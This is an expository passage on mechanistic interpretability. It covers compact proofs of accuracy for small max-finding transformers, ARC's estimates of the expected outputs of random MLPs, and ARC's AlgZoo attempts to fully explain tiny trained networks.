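Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku show separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, which looks more like a combination of partial methods than a single procedure. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, from April 2026, says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic, one of the simplest things they do. The method could also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama3-8B treats numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model given each digit as a separate token might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

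### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Anyone can find a network's accuracy by trying every input, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and no layers of neurons. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 therefore gets only about 53% of the attention, so the model has a fairly small margin on such lists.

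A proof here is a calculation on the weights, together with a mathematical argument that the result can never be higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies, including these three:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tries all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
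| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The separate paths, and how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof has to check only lists with at most three different numbers, because in this kind of model, correct answers on those lists guarantee correct answers on more varied ones. The third saves more work by treating small numbers as a group, since the model gives them little attention weight.

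More understanding made shorter proofs possible, but those proofs gave weaker guarantees. The guarantees were stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely. This makes the method a stricter test than most, because a plausible explanation that leaves out part of the computation gives a weak guarantee.

The main difficulty was small errors that nobody could explain. The attention pattern was very close to a simple rule, and the difference hardly affected the model. But a proof has to allow for errors combining in the worst possible way. A thousand errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3 if their signs are random, but to 10 if they all have the same sign. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

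This happened in a model with one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up over many layers. In a chip, errors don't build up because the gates remove small errors at every step.

They suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded their project, has since pursued this idea. One can sometimes estimate a network's behaviour without running it. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

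In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) extended this kind of calculation to whole networks with random weights. They started with the distribution of the inputs and worked out, layer by layer, how the activations were distributed and varied together. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best estimates were more accurate than those from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

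Their advantage grew for rarer outputs. This could matter for safety, because a million test inputs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. But random networks lack the structure that training creates, so the method doesn't have to account for it. ARC has also launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks.

### The largest network anyone has nearly explained

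ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, in January 2026 with a demanding definition of a full explanation. The explanation must predict a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. ARC's practical test is whether this prediction is at least as accurate as an estimate from running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

ARC has also proposed a stricter test, which counts, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on. For example, finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits to the total. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training used to produce the network.

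The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to say which is smaller. ARC's researchers worked out what its two neurons do and built a perfect version by hand. In that version, the neurons end up holding

ReLU(second − first) and ReLU(first − second).

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first number. If they are 5 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network picks the second. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly unbalanced. The researchers deduced from the size of the imbalance that the network should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to its measured error rate. The explanation relies on about 40 bits of coincidence, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling it complete.

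The next network has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's method of estimating that accuracy is roughly as efficient as testing the network on examples. This is the largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands.

ARC's researchers have so far been unable to fully explain a network with 432 parameters, about an eighth of the number of transistors in the 6502 processor. The network uses 16 neurons to find the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, and that a few others compare it with the latest number. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, and small errors in their approximations added up. They can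 explain several parts of the trained network but still can't predict its accuracy well from its weights.

Researchers have got further by a looser standard. For the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the 34-million-operation proof guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. But by the team's own measure, that proof leaves about 16,000 numbers unexplained, more than the 8,320 parameters in each model.
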